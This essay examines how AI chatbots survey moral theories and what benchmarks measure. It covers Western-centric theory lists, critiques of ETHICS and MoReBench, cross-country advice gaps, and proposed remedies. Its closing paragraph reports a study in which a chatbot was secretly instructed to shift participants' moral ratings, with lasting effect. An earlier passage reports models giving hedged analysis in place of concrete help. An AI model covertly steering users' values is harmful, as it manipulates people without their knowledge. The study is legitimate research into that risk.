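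Suppose an employee asks whether he may refuse to work on Saturdays, and the survey includes the line "Jewish ethics teaches that everyone needs regular rest." A rabbi might well agree that everyone needs rest, but the line leaves out God and presents the reason for the Sabbath as one that applies to everyone. In rabbinic law, the Sabbath is an obligation for Jews, and only a short list of basic laws applies to all humanity. A more accurate line would be "An observant Jew keeps the Sabbath because God commanded the Jewish people to keep it, and doesn't think that non-Jews must." This reason is neither secular nor general, but it explains why an observant colleague might refuse an extra day's pay.

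People trained in one tradition can easily mistake its habits for the neutral way to do philosophy. Garfield and Van Norden (2016) report in *If Philosophy Won't Diversify, Let's Call It What It Really Is* that only 10% of 118 philosophy doctoral programmes in the United States and Canada had a specialist in Chinese philosophy on their regular staff. They propose that a department which regularly teaches only Western philosophy should call itself a "Department of European and American Philosophy". They argue that mathematics departments need no such label because mathematicians everywhere do much the same thing, while non-European philosophers sometimes raise problems that Western philosophers haven't addressed. If they are right, a survey organised around only Western questions will miss part of what other traditions offer, however many it includes.

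Their figures are ten years old and describe departments, so they aren't evidence about what models write. Sympathetic philosophers have also complicated the argument. Indian Philosophy Blog's *Why philosophy departments have focused on the West* (2016) says the reasons for the Western focus "are not all bad ones". According to a reader's comment on Leiter Reports (2016), lecturers present Descartes or Hume as an analytic philosopher, with numbered premises, but most lack the time or skill to do the same for unfamiliar authors they add to a course, who can then seem to argue badly. A survey writer who adds one line on Ubuntu beneath a polished paragraph on Kant risks making Ubuntu seem poorly argued too.

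### How much the need for common terms excuses

The obvious defence of all four assumptions is that nobody can compare views that share no vocabulary. *common themes* (2014) illustrates this with Sidgwick, who regarded egoism and utilitarianism as ethical theories that make competing claims with the same concept of "ought". Many philosophers today would describe the conflict as one between prudence and morality. But if the egoist's "ought" and the utilitarian's "ought" mean different things, both could be right, and they may not disagree. A user with a decision to make also needs to know how each view bears on it, so five accurate accounts in five separate vocabularies would be no use to them.

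This is a good defence of a common question and ordinary words. Anscombe herself calls "should", "needs" and "ought" indispensable in their everyday senses, and objects only to the special moral sense. Van Norden, who wants Confucius taught as routinely as Kant, is willing to call Confucius a virtue ethicist, so he evidently doesn't think borrowed terms always distort the ideas they describe.

The defence doesn't justify requiring the same kind of answer from everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* avoids defining morality by principles or rules, because many philosophers deny that moral considerations can be reduced to them. Hooker, in *Moral Theory and its Role in Everyday Moral Thought and Action*, also looks for a definition of "moral" that doesn't decide in advance between accounts of morality. A survey can follow them by asking "What bears on whether to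 move your father?" instead of "Which option does each theory recommend?" Utilitarians can answer both questions, but Walker could answer only the first without changing her view.

Cueni and Queloz (2021), in *Whence the Demand for Ethical Theory?*, argue that it is appropriate to demand explicit, consistent and justifiable values in public decision-making, but that the strength of this demand should depend on the context. A hospital that rations a drug owes its patients criteria that it can state and apply to all of them, but a daughter deciding about her father owes nobody such a criterion. There is therefore less justification for turning every tradition into a criterion in a survey written for her.

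### A benchmark that confused theories with their surface features

Researchers can make these mistakes too. ETHICS is a large set of test questions that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues wrote to measure what language models know about morality, with separate parts for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024) say it is probably the most-cited dataset of its kind and argue that it doesn't test the three theories at all.

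The deontology questions test whether a model can follow moral rules. The utilitarianism questions ask which of two situations is more pleasant, and the virtue questions ask it to identify character traits. But supporters of all three theories care about rules, happiness and character. A rule utilitarian can be as strict about promises as Kant, but chooses the rules by their results. The theories differ in which consideration they use to explain the others. For a consequentialist, honesty is a virtue because it has good results. For a deontologist, it is a trait of people who reliably do their duty. Virtue ethicists don't try to define it in terms of anything more basic. The questions also equate utilitarianism with maximising pleasure, which only some utilitarians accept.

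A short survey can easily contain the same mistake, in a line such as "Deontology focuses on rules, utilitarianism on happiness and virtue ethics on character." A more accurate line would be "All three theories treat rules, happiness and character as important, but they differ on which of these explains why the others matter."

Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, who trained as philosophers, also labelled 100 random questions from each part themselves. They disagreed with the official answer for 19% of the utilitarianism pairs. They thought 17% of the utilitarianism questions and 8% of the deontology questions needed more context. A model could answer 18% of the deontology questions just by knowing what is physically impossible. To invent an example, a model can reject "I can't feed the cat because I live on the sun" without understanding anything about duty.

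These percentages are less certain than the conceptual criticism. With a sample of 100, the 95% interval around 19% runs from about 13% to 28%. The disagreements also don't prove that the official answers were wrong, because studying philosophy doesn't make someone an expert at judging which of two afternoons is more pleasant.

Some later researchers have defined the theories more carefully. For example, MoReBench doesn't reduce virtue ethics to character words, and *OMIT the Action* doesn't reduce Kant's ethics to following rules. But a good definition doesn't guarantee that the test questions measure what it describes, and two examples can't show that benchmarks in general have corrected the mistake. Someone could find out by repeating Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin's check on newer benchmarks.

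### Advice to users from ten countries

If models treat moral questions as an individual's choices, the habit may show up in their advice. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or leave ageing parents for a job abroad. Some versions were in English and others in the user's language, and some added a sentence such as "I am from India." Two other language models scored each of the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and Jeripity Venkata averaged the two scores. He then subtracted a value for the user's country, based on an international opinion poll called the World Values Survey:

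gap = score of the advice − value from the poll

A positive gap is supposed to mean that the advice was more individualist than people in that country are. The average gap was +0.76 overall, +0.92 for GPT-5.4, +0.89 for Claude and +0.46 for Gemini. The table gives rounded averages for six of the countries, calculated from the paper's published scores.

| Country | Score of the advice | Value from the poll | Gap |
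|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.9 | 2.1 | +1.9 |
| Russia | 4.0 | 2.8 | +1.2 |
| China | 3.7 | 2.5 | +1.2 |
| India | 3.0 | 2.2 | +0.8 |
| United States | 4.2 | 3.6 | +0.6 |
| Japan | 3.7 | 4.1 | −0.4 |

The paper's abstract lists Nigeria and India as the countries with the largest gaps, but in the paper's own figures Russia and China both have larger gaps than India. The advice to Indian users was the least individualist of all, with a score almost exactly at the neutral value of 3.

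Japan is the only country with a negative gap. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models hold an outdated stereotype of the Japanese as group-minded. The scores don't really support this, because the advice to Japanese users was on the individualist side of neutral and about as individualist as the advice to Chinese users. Japan is an exception because its poll value is the highest of the ten.

The poll values are doubtful. Japan gets exactly 5.00 for attitudes to divorce and Nigeria exactly 1.00. The paper explains such values as national averages at the end of the answer scale, which would require every Japanese respondent to give the most accepting answer. It seems more likely that the scaling set the lowest country in some group to 1 and the highest to 5. In that case, Japan's 5.00 means that it ranked first in that group, and subtracting that value from a score on a different scale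 tells us little. Some matches between dilemmas and poll questions are also strange. For example, the paper compares advice about seeing a therapist with answers to a question about religion.

The advice scores by themselves are better evidence, since every country's average was at least 3. But most of the dilemmas come from someone who already leans towards the individualist option. In one, a newly married woman whose husband wants her to stay at home writes, "I do not want to give up my career." An adviser who sided with whoever was asking would look like an individualist. The two scoring models also had access to each user's country, which may have influenced their scores, and no one from those countries checked the scores. The safest conclusion is that three recent models tended to support the user's wishes in family matters. They were more cautious about work, and often advised users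 not to challenge a manager openly.

### Larson's charge

In the blog post *The AI Ethics Illusion*, Larson complains that a model seems to offer a broad range of moral thought because it can explain utilitarianism, deontology, virtue ethics, care ethics and relativism. But when a user asks a concrete question, such as whether to say a harsh thing to a partner who deserves it, he says the model guides the user by values that its designers chose. Larson thinks the openness of the survey makes people less wary, so they don't notice how narrow the advice is.

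Larson calls this a contradiction, which is too strong. A philosophy lecturer can teach five theories fairly and then advise a friend from her own convictions without contradicting herself. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin doubt that people who act morally usually do so by applying a general theory, so a gap between the theories someone can explain and the advice they give is normal. Larson's own view that individual cases don't obey rules also counts against him, because it implies that a model would give no better advice if it applied all five theories to each case.

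The evidence partly supports the charge that models advise from a single outlook. The AllFaith researchers found that models rarely mention religion in everyday advice, and the ten-country study found that they tend to take the user's side. But in that study the advice also varied with the user's country and was more cautious about work, which doesn't look like one fixed outlook. Larson offers no tests or data of his own, and no evidence that designers chose these values deliberately.

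His most interesting claim is that reading a balanced survey of moral theories makes people less critical of the advice that follows. Researchers could test this by showing such a survey to half the participants, giving all of them the same slanted advice, and asking what the advice left out. They could also check the models directly by requesting a survey and advice about the same dilemma in separate chats, then counting how many of the survey's reasons appear in the advice.

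## Finding out why models offer the usual theories

A developer who wants a model to mention Confucian ethics unprompted needs to know why it doesn't already. Adding books about Confucius to the training texts would achieve little if the model can already describe his ethics well but leaves them out because people gave higher ratings to answers with short lists. The table separates four possible causes.

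| Possible cause | Evidence that would show it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The texts the model learned from | Theories that are common in the texts' lists are also common in the model's surveys | Add texts that cover other traditions |
| Training on human preferences | The model's lists get narrower during this stage of training | Change what raters reward |
| The developer's written instructions | The same model gives a different list when only the instructions change | Rewrite the instructions |
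| The tests used to judge moral reasoning | Training or selection by a test makes models favour the theories in it | Add traditions to the tests |

Researchers could separate some of these causes by testing the same model at several stages of its development. A model trained only on texts continues a document instead of answering a question, so they would give every version the same opening to complete, such as "The main ethical theories are". Suppose care ethics appears in 30% of the lists before preference training, in 12% afterwards, and still in 12% when the researchers add the company's instructions. Preference training would then account for the whole drop. No published study appears to make this comparison for moral theories, so the evidence for each cause is indirect.

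### How three theories became the standard list

The usual three theories are a fairly recent selection. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick compared egoism, utilitarianism and intuitionism, the view that people can see directly that some kinds of act are right. In 1930 the British philosopher C. D. Broad divided theories into teleological ones, which judge acts by the good they bring about, and deontological ones, which don't. Textbook writers adopted this division, which has no separate category for virtue ethics. Interest in the virtues revived after Anscombe's 1958 article and grew after Alasdair MacIntyre published *After Virtue* in 1981.

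By the 1990s, three philosophers could present the choice between moral theories as a three-way debate. In *Three Methods of Ethics* (Baron, Pettit and Slote, 1997), Marcia Baron defends Kantian ethics, Philip Pettit consequentialism and Michael Slote virtue ethics, and each replies to the other two. The essays came from a conference that Monash University's philosophy department held in June 1995. The publisher says the three approaches had gained "particular prominence" during the previous decade, and claims on the back cover that no earlier volume had brought them together in this way. Publishers exaggerate, but the second claim would have been hard to make if the three-way comparison had been standard for generations.

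Stephen Darwall's endorsement makes a broader claim than the publisher's description, calling the approaches "the three major traditions in ethical philosophy". An approach can be prominent among English-speaking philosophers for a decade without being a major tradition in ethics as a whole. Michael Smith's endorsement recommends the book to beginning students and their teachers, and a student who met the list described this way would have had no reason to notice the difference.

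Not all philosophers accepted the way the list divides the field. Singleton (2002), in *Virtue Ethics, Kantian Ethics and Consequentialism*, argues that the usual contrast between virtue ethicists who ask about character and everyone else who asks about right acts is a mistake. Singleton puts virtue ethics and Kantian ethics on one side and consequentialism on the other. If Slote is right that care ethics is a form of virtue ethics, the list of three already includes it.

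A single book can't show how the list spread, and teachers may have used it before 1997. But by 2020 the three options were familiar enough for the PhilPapers survey to use them as the named answers to its normative ethics question.

### How far the texts could explain it

Developers first train a model to predict how a text continues. If most course outlines, textbooks and encyclopedia entries that list "the main ethical theories" give the usual three, a model that predicts well will give them too. This explanation is plausible and doesn't require anyone at the company to be biased. If it is right, models from different companies should give similar lists, since the companies use much of the same public text.

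Researchers could test fairly directly whether models list the usual theories because their training texts do. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo models, so researchers could find passages that list ethical theories, count how many include care ethics or Ubuntu, and compare those rates with the rates in the models' own lists. A close match would support the explanation but not prove it, because the people who rate models' answers have read the same textbooks, and their ratings could also produce the match. Researchers could get stronger evidence by training two small models on the same texts, except with the passages that list the usual three theories removed for one of them.

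The nearest existing evidence comes from *Writing literature reviews with AI* (Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had a model review research on changing food systems, using different selections from the same 280 papers. When the model chose the papers, its review was mainstream, technocratic and politically neutral. When the researchers chose them, and included more work from outside the dominant Western research community, the same model with the same prompt wrote a review that was critical and attentive to power. The researchers had not asked for either orientation. The two selections overlapped by only 20%.

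This shows that a model can adopt the outlook of its sources in a summary without being told to. But the model had the papers in front of it, while a model listing moral theories relies on whatever it retained from training. The comparison was also qualitative and covered one subject, and the researchers were judging reviews in their own field. Lahlou and colleagues attribute the model's mainstream selection to its statistical nature. This is a reasonable guess, but their comparison doesn't test it. Their "bias of ignorance" applies closely to moral theories. They found that prompting could correct most of the faults, but only if the user knew the subject well enough to spot them.

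### Knowing a tradition without offering it

Comparing answers to questions that do and don't name Ubuntu can show whether a model can explain the tradition but doesn't bring it up unprompted. Even then, the training texts may be the cause of the omission. A model trained on excellent books about Ubuntu, but also on thousands of lists of "the main ethical theories" that omit it, could explain Ubuntu well on request and still never list it. The remedy in that case is to change the lists in the training texts rather than to add facts about Ubuntu.

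Davelle Akosua Ampofo-Twumasi, a student at Kenyon College, tried the comparison on a small scale for a 2026 poster in *IPHS 300*, AI for Humanity. The student gave five dilemmas to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each model answered once without Ubuntu being mentioned and once with it named. The answers were scored on seven features of Ubuntu thought, such as dignity, reciprocity and including other people in the decision.

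All four models reasoned in what the poster calls Western individualist terms when they weren't given the name. When they were, DeepSeek scored 57 out of 70 and Claude 56, but GPT and Gemini scored only 32 each. The gaps were largest for reciprocity and the inclusion of others. Taken at face value, these results mean that DeepSeek and Claude could reason in this way but didn't until they were given the name, while the name alone was not enough to get GPT and Gemini to do so.

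This is student work on five dilemmas, so the ranking of the models could easily change. If the dilemmas counted equally, each was worth 14 points, so the 25-point gap between DeepSeek and the bottom two models is smaller than the total for two dilemmas. A model could also score well by repeating phrases about community without reasoning any differently. A low score could have more than one explanation too, since GPT-5.4 might be able to say much more about Ubuntu but respond to the name as if it called for only a brief mention. A follow-up question, such as "What would an Ubuntu philosopher object to in your answer?", would help to show whether it can say more.

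### Scores for five Western theories

*MoReBench* includes a larger test, MoReBench-Theory, of what models can do when someone names a theory. It has 150 scenarios, 30 for each of five theories: Kantian deontology, Benthamite act utilitarianism, Aristotelian virtue ethics, Scanlon's contractualism and Gauthier's contractarianism. For each scenario, experts in moral philosophy wrote a rubric, which lists things that good reasoning under the assigned theory should include or avoid, weighted by importance. A language model, GPT-oss-120b, then checked the reasoning of 14 models against the rubrics. A perfect score is 100.

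| Theory | Mean score | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Kantian deontology | 65.9 | not given here |
| Act utilitarianism | 64.8 | not given here |
| Virtue ethics | 58.0 | 27.9 and 74.7 |
| Contractarianism | 56.7 | 27.3 and 72.2 |
| Contractualism | not given here | 41.3 and 72.0 |

The researchers found that the models did significantly better on deontology and utilitarianism than on virtue ethics and contractarianism. They report no such difference for contractualism, so its average probably fell between the two groups.

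The researchers suggest that models offer the usual theories either because academic writers discuss Kantian and utilitarian ethics more, or because preference training rewards these theories indirectly, through the reasons people give for preferring an answer. They test neither explanation, and their scores can't distinguish between them because both predict the same ranking.

The ranking may partly reflect the rubrics. Each theory had its own scenarios and criteria, so virtue ethics could have scored lower because its rubrics were stricter. The significance test allows for some models being better than others overall, but if one theory's rubrics were harder, every model would tend to score lower on it, and the test would count that as a real difference between theories.

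The lowest scores may also be due to summaries that left out some of the models' reasoning. The benchmark's main results are for the reasoning that models produce before they answer, and companies such as Google usually release only summaries of it. This may have affected Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 27.9 on virtue ethics.

According to the published percentages, 29 of the 53 experts who wrote the benchmark's rubrics came from the United States, nine from the United Kingdom, six from Canada, two each from India and Australia, and one each from Spain, Finland, Mexico, Korea and New Zealand. None came from China or any African country. The group was well qualified to write rubrics for these five theories. It would be less qualified to write them for Ubuntu or Islamic ethics, which it wasn't asked to do.

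### A reanalysis of the rubrics

Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that the benchmark underestimates models. They studied its 500 public cases, which come from the main test and not from MoReBench-Theory. Under the benchmark's instructions, a criterion should describe what most good answers would include and not depend on one line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 criteria against this rule and proposed rewrites, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. The revisions changed 44% of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

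That gain is twice the 9.2 points that separate deontology from contractarianism in MoReBench-Theory. So if the rubrics for one theory were somewhat more specific than those for another, the wording alone could produce the ranking, though nobody has shown that it did. The gain also doesn't prove that the original criteria were wrong, because looser criteria are easier to meet and language models decided which ones to loosen.

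Another experiment by Zhu and Lazar is more useful for separating what a model knows from what it offers. They asked models to write rubrics for 100 cases, as the human experts had done. Claude Opus 4.6's rubrics captured 89% of the content of the human ones, while its ordinary answers to the same cases scored 70.9. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 88% and 68.2. Models can evidently list many considerations that they leave out of their ordinary answers.

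The size of this gap is uncertain. The models' rubrics only had to contain the underlying moral point, but the ordinary answers had to satisfy the criterion as written. Mistral 7B v0.1, a small model from 2023, also scores 85.7% on this measure, above Gemini 2.5 Pro at 83.6%, so the measure probably doesn't distinguish well between deep and shallow knowledge. And the experiment tested considerations, such as who might lose trust in whom, rather than traditions. Its results make it more likely that models have learned about theories they don't list, but don't show which ones.

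### Training on preferences

After a model has learned from texts, developers usually train it further on people's judgments. Raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the first model to produce answers with higher predicted ratings. Raters who had studied the usual three theories at university might prefer a list they recognised, and others might prefer a shorter answer. Either preference could remove care ethics from a model's surveys, even if no rater objected to the theory.

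An inexpensive experiment could show whether raters prefer the usual theories. Researchers would show people two overviews of moral theories, equal in length and quality, and ask which is better. One would cover the usual three theories, and the other would replace one of them with Confucian ethics. If people chose the usual list much more than half the time, preference training could well be narrowing what models offer.

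Differences between companies suggest that later training affects whether a model gives a survey at all. *MoReBench* reports that two Claude models often gave a detached analysis and a compromise instead of concrete steps. In one trace, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote, "I should provide a balanced analysis that considers multiple ethical frameworks". It met 32% of the criteria for a helpful outcome, compared with 68% for GPT-5 at its high setting. The companies' training texts overlap a good deal, so a difference this large is probably due partly to later training or instructions. The difference does little to explain which theories end up in the survey.

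*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026), published by Google DeepMind, tests a related kind of training. A small model, Gemma-4 4B, argued each of 156 dilemmas from classic novels under five assigned ethical frameworks. It wrote eight arguments for every prompt, compared them in pairs, and was rewarded for the ones it judged better. After this training, the share of indirect, hedged replies to everyday advice questions fell from 25.5% to 6.2%.

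The training changed the model's style much more than its philosophy. The model used "must" and "should" more often under every framework, and its Kantian vocabulary declined in Kantian arguments, from 21.9 to 18.9 words per thousand. So rewarding answers can make a model's hesitant advice decisive without tying it to any school of moral philosophy. But each prompt assigned the framework, so the experiment couldn't show which theories the model would have used otherwise. The reward also came from the model's own judgments, not from human raters, although those judgments agreed reasonably well with human ratings of other arguments.

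### Developers' written instructions

Companies also write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's main document of this kind is the Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as its formal framework for model behaviour. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists headings from an earlier version, including "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". When OpenAI announced an update, it also endorsed "intellectual freedom", meaning that AI should help people explore and debate even controversial topics.

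The rule most relevant to moral theories was the Spec's ban on steering users by selectively emphasising some perspectives or leaving out key ones, as described in Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*. One example was climate policy, where a model should give both economic and environmental arguments. The rule might explain why a model answers a moral question with several theories, but not why it lists the usual three. The model would still have to decide which perspectives are "key", and if it based that decision on its training texts, it could list those three and comply.

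Anthropic's equivalent document, which it calls a constitution, requires Claude's standards of honesty to be "substantially higher" than those in typical human ethics, according to The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*. The article reports that recent Claude models gave the most deontological responses in Philosophy Bench, a test by Benedict Brady, and differed most from other models on honesty. Claude Opus 4.7 carried out only 24% of requests that would break a deontological principle. These results are consistent with a written instruction shaping the models' conduct, but Anthropic could have produced them through its choice of raters or examples. A rule about honesty also has no obvious bearing on whether Claude mentions Islamic ethics.

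Experiments with system prompts give better evidence because the researcher changes only the instruction. According to The Decoder, Gemini 3.1 Pro shifted its ethical leaning the most when given a system prompt to reason in a deontological or consequentialist way. Across models, deontological instructions generally had a stronger effect than consequentialist ones. Instructions can also widen the range of views a model offers, as the system prompt that called for several worldviews did in WorldView-Bench. To find out whether a company's instructions narrow that range, researchers would need to remove them and again count the theories the model offers. That is easy for a system prompt but not for a document that the company has used in training.

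### How a list passes from test to test

Researchers who study a model's moral reasoning need a list of theories, and it is simplest to borrow one. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* uses the same five theories as MoReBench-Theory. It says it follows that benchmark and mentions the 53 experts who wrote the benchmark's rubrics. But the experts didn't choose the five theories. The benchmark's researchers gave them a theory to reason from, so their expertise is no evidence that these are the right theories to include.

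Borrowing the list also limits what the later study can find. Its scoring model had to divide 100 points among the five theories for every step of a model's reasoning. As with Madur's labels, reasoning from any other tradition had to be counted under one of them. The highest-scoring theory at each step averaged only 24 to 29 points, when an even split would give each theory 20. Scores this close could come from reasoning that combines several theories, as the researchers believe, or from reasoning that fits none of them well.

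Other researchers chose similar lists in different ways. The list in *OMIT the Action* matches MoReBench-Theory's except that it has care ethics instead of contractarianism. Its researchers chose theories that are "widely discussed in normative ethics" and that start from contrasting ideas. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues include the usual three theories, social contract theory and care ethics, and credit two earlier papers. They concede that all five theories come from Western philosophy and that the list leaves out non-Western and communal ethics.

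Some tests cover only the usual theories. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) tested whether twelve recent models can reason from a moral principle to a verdict, using arguments from encyclopedia articles on the usual three theories. Philosophy Bench places each response to its 100 scenarios on a single scale between consequentialism and deontology. A care ethicist who refused to deceive a patient because the deception would damage their relationship would probably count as a deontologist on that scale.

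| Test or study | Theories |
|---|---|
| MoReBench-Theory | Deontology, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, contractualism, contractarianism |
| *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories* | The same five |
| *OMIT the Action* | Deontology, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, contractualism, care ethics |
| De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues | Deontology, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, social contract theory, care ethics |
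| Kierans and colleagues | Deontology, consequentialism, virtue ethics |
| Philosophy Bench | Deontology, consequentialism |

Each choice is defensible for a particular study. A researcher comparing two theories doesn't have to include ten, and well-known theories have clear definitions and many experts. But readers may be misled if they treat the combined results as a picture of how models reason about ethics. None of these six could show that a model had become better or worse at Confucian ethics. Researchers who reuse earlier work can also repeat its errors, as when they take questions from ETHICS that measure a theory's surface features.

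These findings show that the tests share a narrow range of theories, but not that they cause models to offer a narrow range. The tests could have that effect only if developers trained models on them, or chose between versions of a model by their scores, and doing so changed which theories the models list. The DeepMind experiment comes closest to this, because it used a list of five theories in training. Its researchers could ask the model for the main ethical theories a few hundred times before and after that training, and check whether it mentioned Confucian ethics, Ubuntu and other traditions outside the five less often afterwards. They have not released the trained models, so for now only they can run this check.

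## Writing a fairer survey

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Is it wrong to move my ageing mother into a care home against her wishes?" Here is an invented reply in the usual style:

> There are three main ethical theories. Consequentialists judge actions by their results. If the care home would keep your mother safe and reduce your stress, moving her would probably produce the most well-being overall. Deontologists follow moral rules regardless of the consequences. They would say that overriding her wishes is wrong, even if she might come to harm at home. Virtue ethicists ask what a compassionate and wise person would do. Such a person would listen to your mother, consider everyone's needs and act out of love. The decision is yours, but what matters most is that your mother is safe and well cared for.

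The theories get 28, 26 and 27 words, so checking only the length of the entries would not reveal the list's faults.

The reply's worst omission is the factual question of whether the mother can still decide for herself. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires people to assume that an adult can make her own decisions unless someone establishes that she can't, and an unwise decision isn't enough to establish that. If she understands the risks, the user may have no power to move her. The reply also leaves out paid help at home, as well as the views of care ethicists, who would ask who looks after her now, and Confucians, who would raise filial duty.

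The closing sentence puts safety above everything else, which favours the move and leaves out the mother's wishes, which the question was about. Only the deontologists' entry includes a drawback.

The consequentialist counts the mother's safety and the user's stress but not the mother's misery at losing her home, which any utilitarian would count. The deontologist doesn't seem to care whether the mother gets hurt, although many deontologists recognise a duty to protect people. The entry on virtue ethics would fit any decision the user made.

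### The same answer rewritten

> The first question is whether your mother still understands the risks of staying at home. If she does, the law may not let you move her, and you would need to consider what you can fairly ask of her. If she doesn't, someone has to decide for her, but what she wants still matters. Here are five views in random order, each giving a reason that the others don't. Care ethicists would ask what she fears losing, who looks after her now, why the work fell to that person, and how you would stay close after a move. Critics say this doesn't settle what to do when her needs conflict with yours. Kantians think an adult who understands a risk may choose to run it, and that tricking or bullying her into moving would fail to respect her. Critics say this gives little help once she no longer understands. Many Confucians think you owe her care and respect because you are her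 child, and that you should object gently to a choice you think is mistaken. Critics say such duties can be too heavy for whoever does the caring, often a daughter. Utilitarians compare how everyone's life would go, including her grief at leaving home and your exhaustion if she stays. Critics say that enough relief for the family could outweigh her wishes. Aristotelians ask whether moving her now would be callous, cowardly or sensible, given what you have done and could still do. Critics say this depends on good judgement, which a worried person may lack. I have left out contractualism, Ubuntu and religious teaching about honouring parents, but I can discuss any of these, or help that might let her stay at home.

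This version has 283 words instead of 110, which is a lot to read on a phone in a hospital corridor. It also has its own slants. The last sentence offers help with staying at home but not with moving, so it leans towards the mother. Four of the five views are Western. The Confucian entry leaves out the disagreement among Confucians about what a child should do if gentle objections fail.

### Five remedies compared

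The rewrite combines several remedies, which correct different faults.

| Remedy | What it corrects | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengthen the list | Missing views | A longer answer | Thin or wrong entries on unfamiliar views |
| State the rule of selection and name what is missing | Omissions that readers can't see | A few sentences | The rule doesn't match the list |
| Ask which traditions matter to the user | Views of no interest to this user | An extra exchange | Users pick what they already believe |
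| Start from considerations, not theories | Jargon and forced verdicts | Names that readers could look up | The considerations are a selection too |
| Vary the order | An advantage for one theory across many readers | Almost nothing | Each reader still sees only one order |

A longer list covers more views, but some may be token entries. A line such as "Ubuntu emphasises community, so involve the whole family" would add nothing to the entry on care ethics, and it might convince the user that there is nothing more to learn about Ubuntu. Models may also describe unfamiliar views badly. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) concludes that the models it tested made countries seem to agree on moral questions more than they do in international polls. The study tested judgments about particular acts, not descriptions of traditions, so it is only a reason for caution.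 A sensible rule is to add a view only if it supplies a new reason, and to have someone who knows the tradition read the entry.

**Stating the rule and naming omissions** takes 42 words in the rewrite. The user can then ask about religious teaching even if she would never have noticed that it was missing. But a model can state a rule that it didn't follow. "These are the most relevant views" is an especially weak rule, because different models, and even repeated runs of the same model, often disagree about what is relevant. *MET* had models pick the most relevant items for a dilemma from a fixed menu. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, repeated runs of the same model scored 0.47 and different models scored 0.26. "Each gives a reason that the others don't" is a better rule because a reader can check it against the list.

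**Asking the user** which traditions matter would spare an atheist three paragraphs of theology. The obvious worry is that a user who wants to move her mother will choose utilitarianism and get permission. An experiment suggests that this isn't inevitable. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people in the United States or Britain with a questionnaire. They used the scores to work out which option each person's values favoured in eight everyday dilemmas, and then showed everyone advice from three chatbots:

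- one recommended the favoured option and appealed to the person's own values
- one recommended the favoured option but appealed to a competing value
- one appealed to the person's own values but recommended the opposite option.

Asked which chatbot they would rather consult, participants picked the one that argued from their values against their preferred option 40% of the time, 8 points more often than the one that shared their values and supported that option. People may welcome an argument against their side if it starts from something they care about. For instance, a chatbot could tell a Confucian user that a good care home might honour her mother better than an exhausted daughter can.

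Park and colleagues inferred the favoured option from the questionnaire, so some participants may have liked the "opposite" advice because they agreed with it. The preference weakened when participants considered using the chatbots for new tasks. Asking also can't help with traditions the user has never heard of, so it is safer to ask after giving a short survey than before.

**Starting from considerations** would mean listing the mother's wishes, her safety, the user's health, any promises, the cost and who does the caring. Most people would find this easier to use than a list of theories, and it suits moral thinkers who don't offer a test for right acts. But the list above is selective too, since it leaves out what a child owes a parent. Readers are less likely to notice that omission than a missing heading such as "Confucian ethics" in a list of traditions. The user also learns no names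 to search for, though giving each reason and then saying who holds it avoids most of this problem.

**Varying the order** prevents a position effect from favouring the same theory in millions of chats, but an individual reader may still be swayed by whichever view comes first. Each entry must also make sense in any position. A model that writes "in random order" may not have randomised anything, so the developer's software should shuffle the entries. Some parts should stay fixed, such as the question of whether the mother can decide for herself, which belongs at the top because the rest of the answer depends on it.

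A writer with room for only one remedy should state the rule for choosing theories and name the ones left out. This takes little space and lets readers ask for whatever the other remedies would have added.

### The case for giving a verdict

The user asked whether the move would be wrong, and even the rewritten survey doesn't say. A critic could argue that an openly stated view would serve her better, for example:

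> If your mother understands the risks, moving her against her will would be wrong, because where she lives is her decision. If she doesn't, it could be right if you have tried help at home first. A serious danger to her neighbours would change this answer.

The user can dispute every part of this. She might answer that she can't afford help at home, or that her mother understands the risks on some days and not on others. A survey is harder to dispute because it attributes every claim to somebody else.

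Models tend to give noncommittal answers when these are allowed. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models to state their preferences and allowed the answers "depends" and "equal preference". The models gave one of those two answers 48% to 100% of the time. "It depends" may well be the correct answer about a care home, but the user also needs to know what it depends on, which she can learn from the short verdict.

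The critic can add that hidden influence is worse than open influence. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people at a Hong Kong university to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. The participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to lower their high ratings and raise their low ones. Among the 47 who returned two weeks later, the ratings it was told to lower went from 7.5 on a nine-point scale before the chat to 7.0 right after it and 6.8 at the follow-up. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than one that avoided moral subjects.

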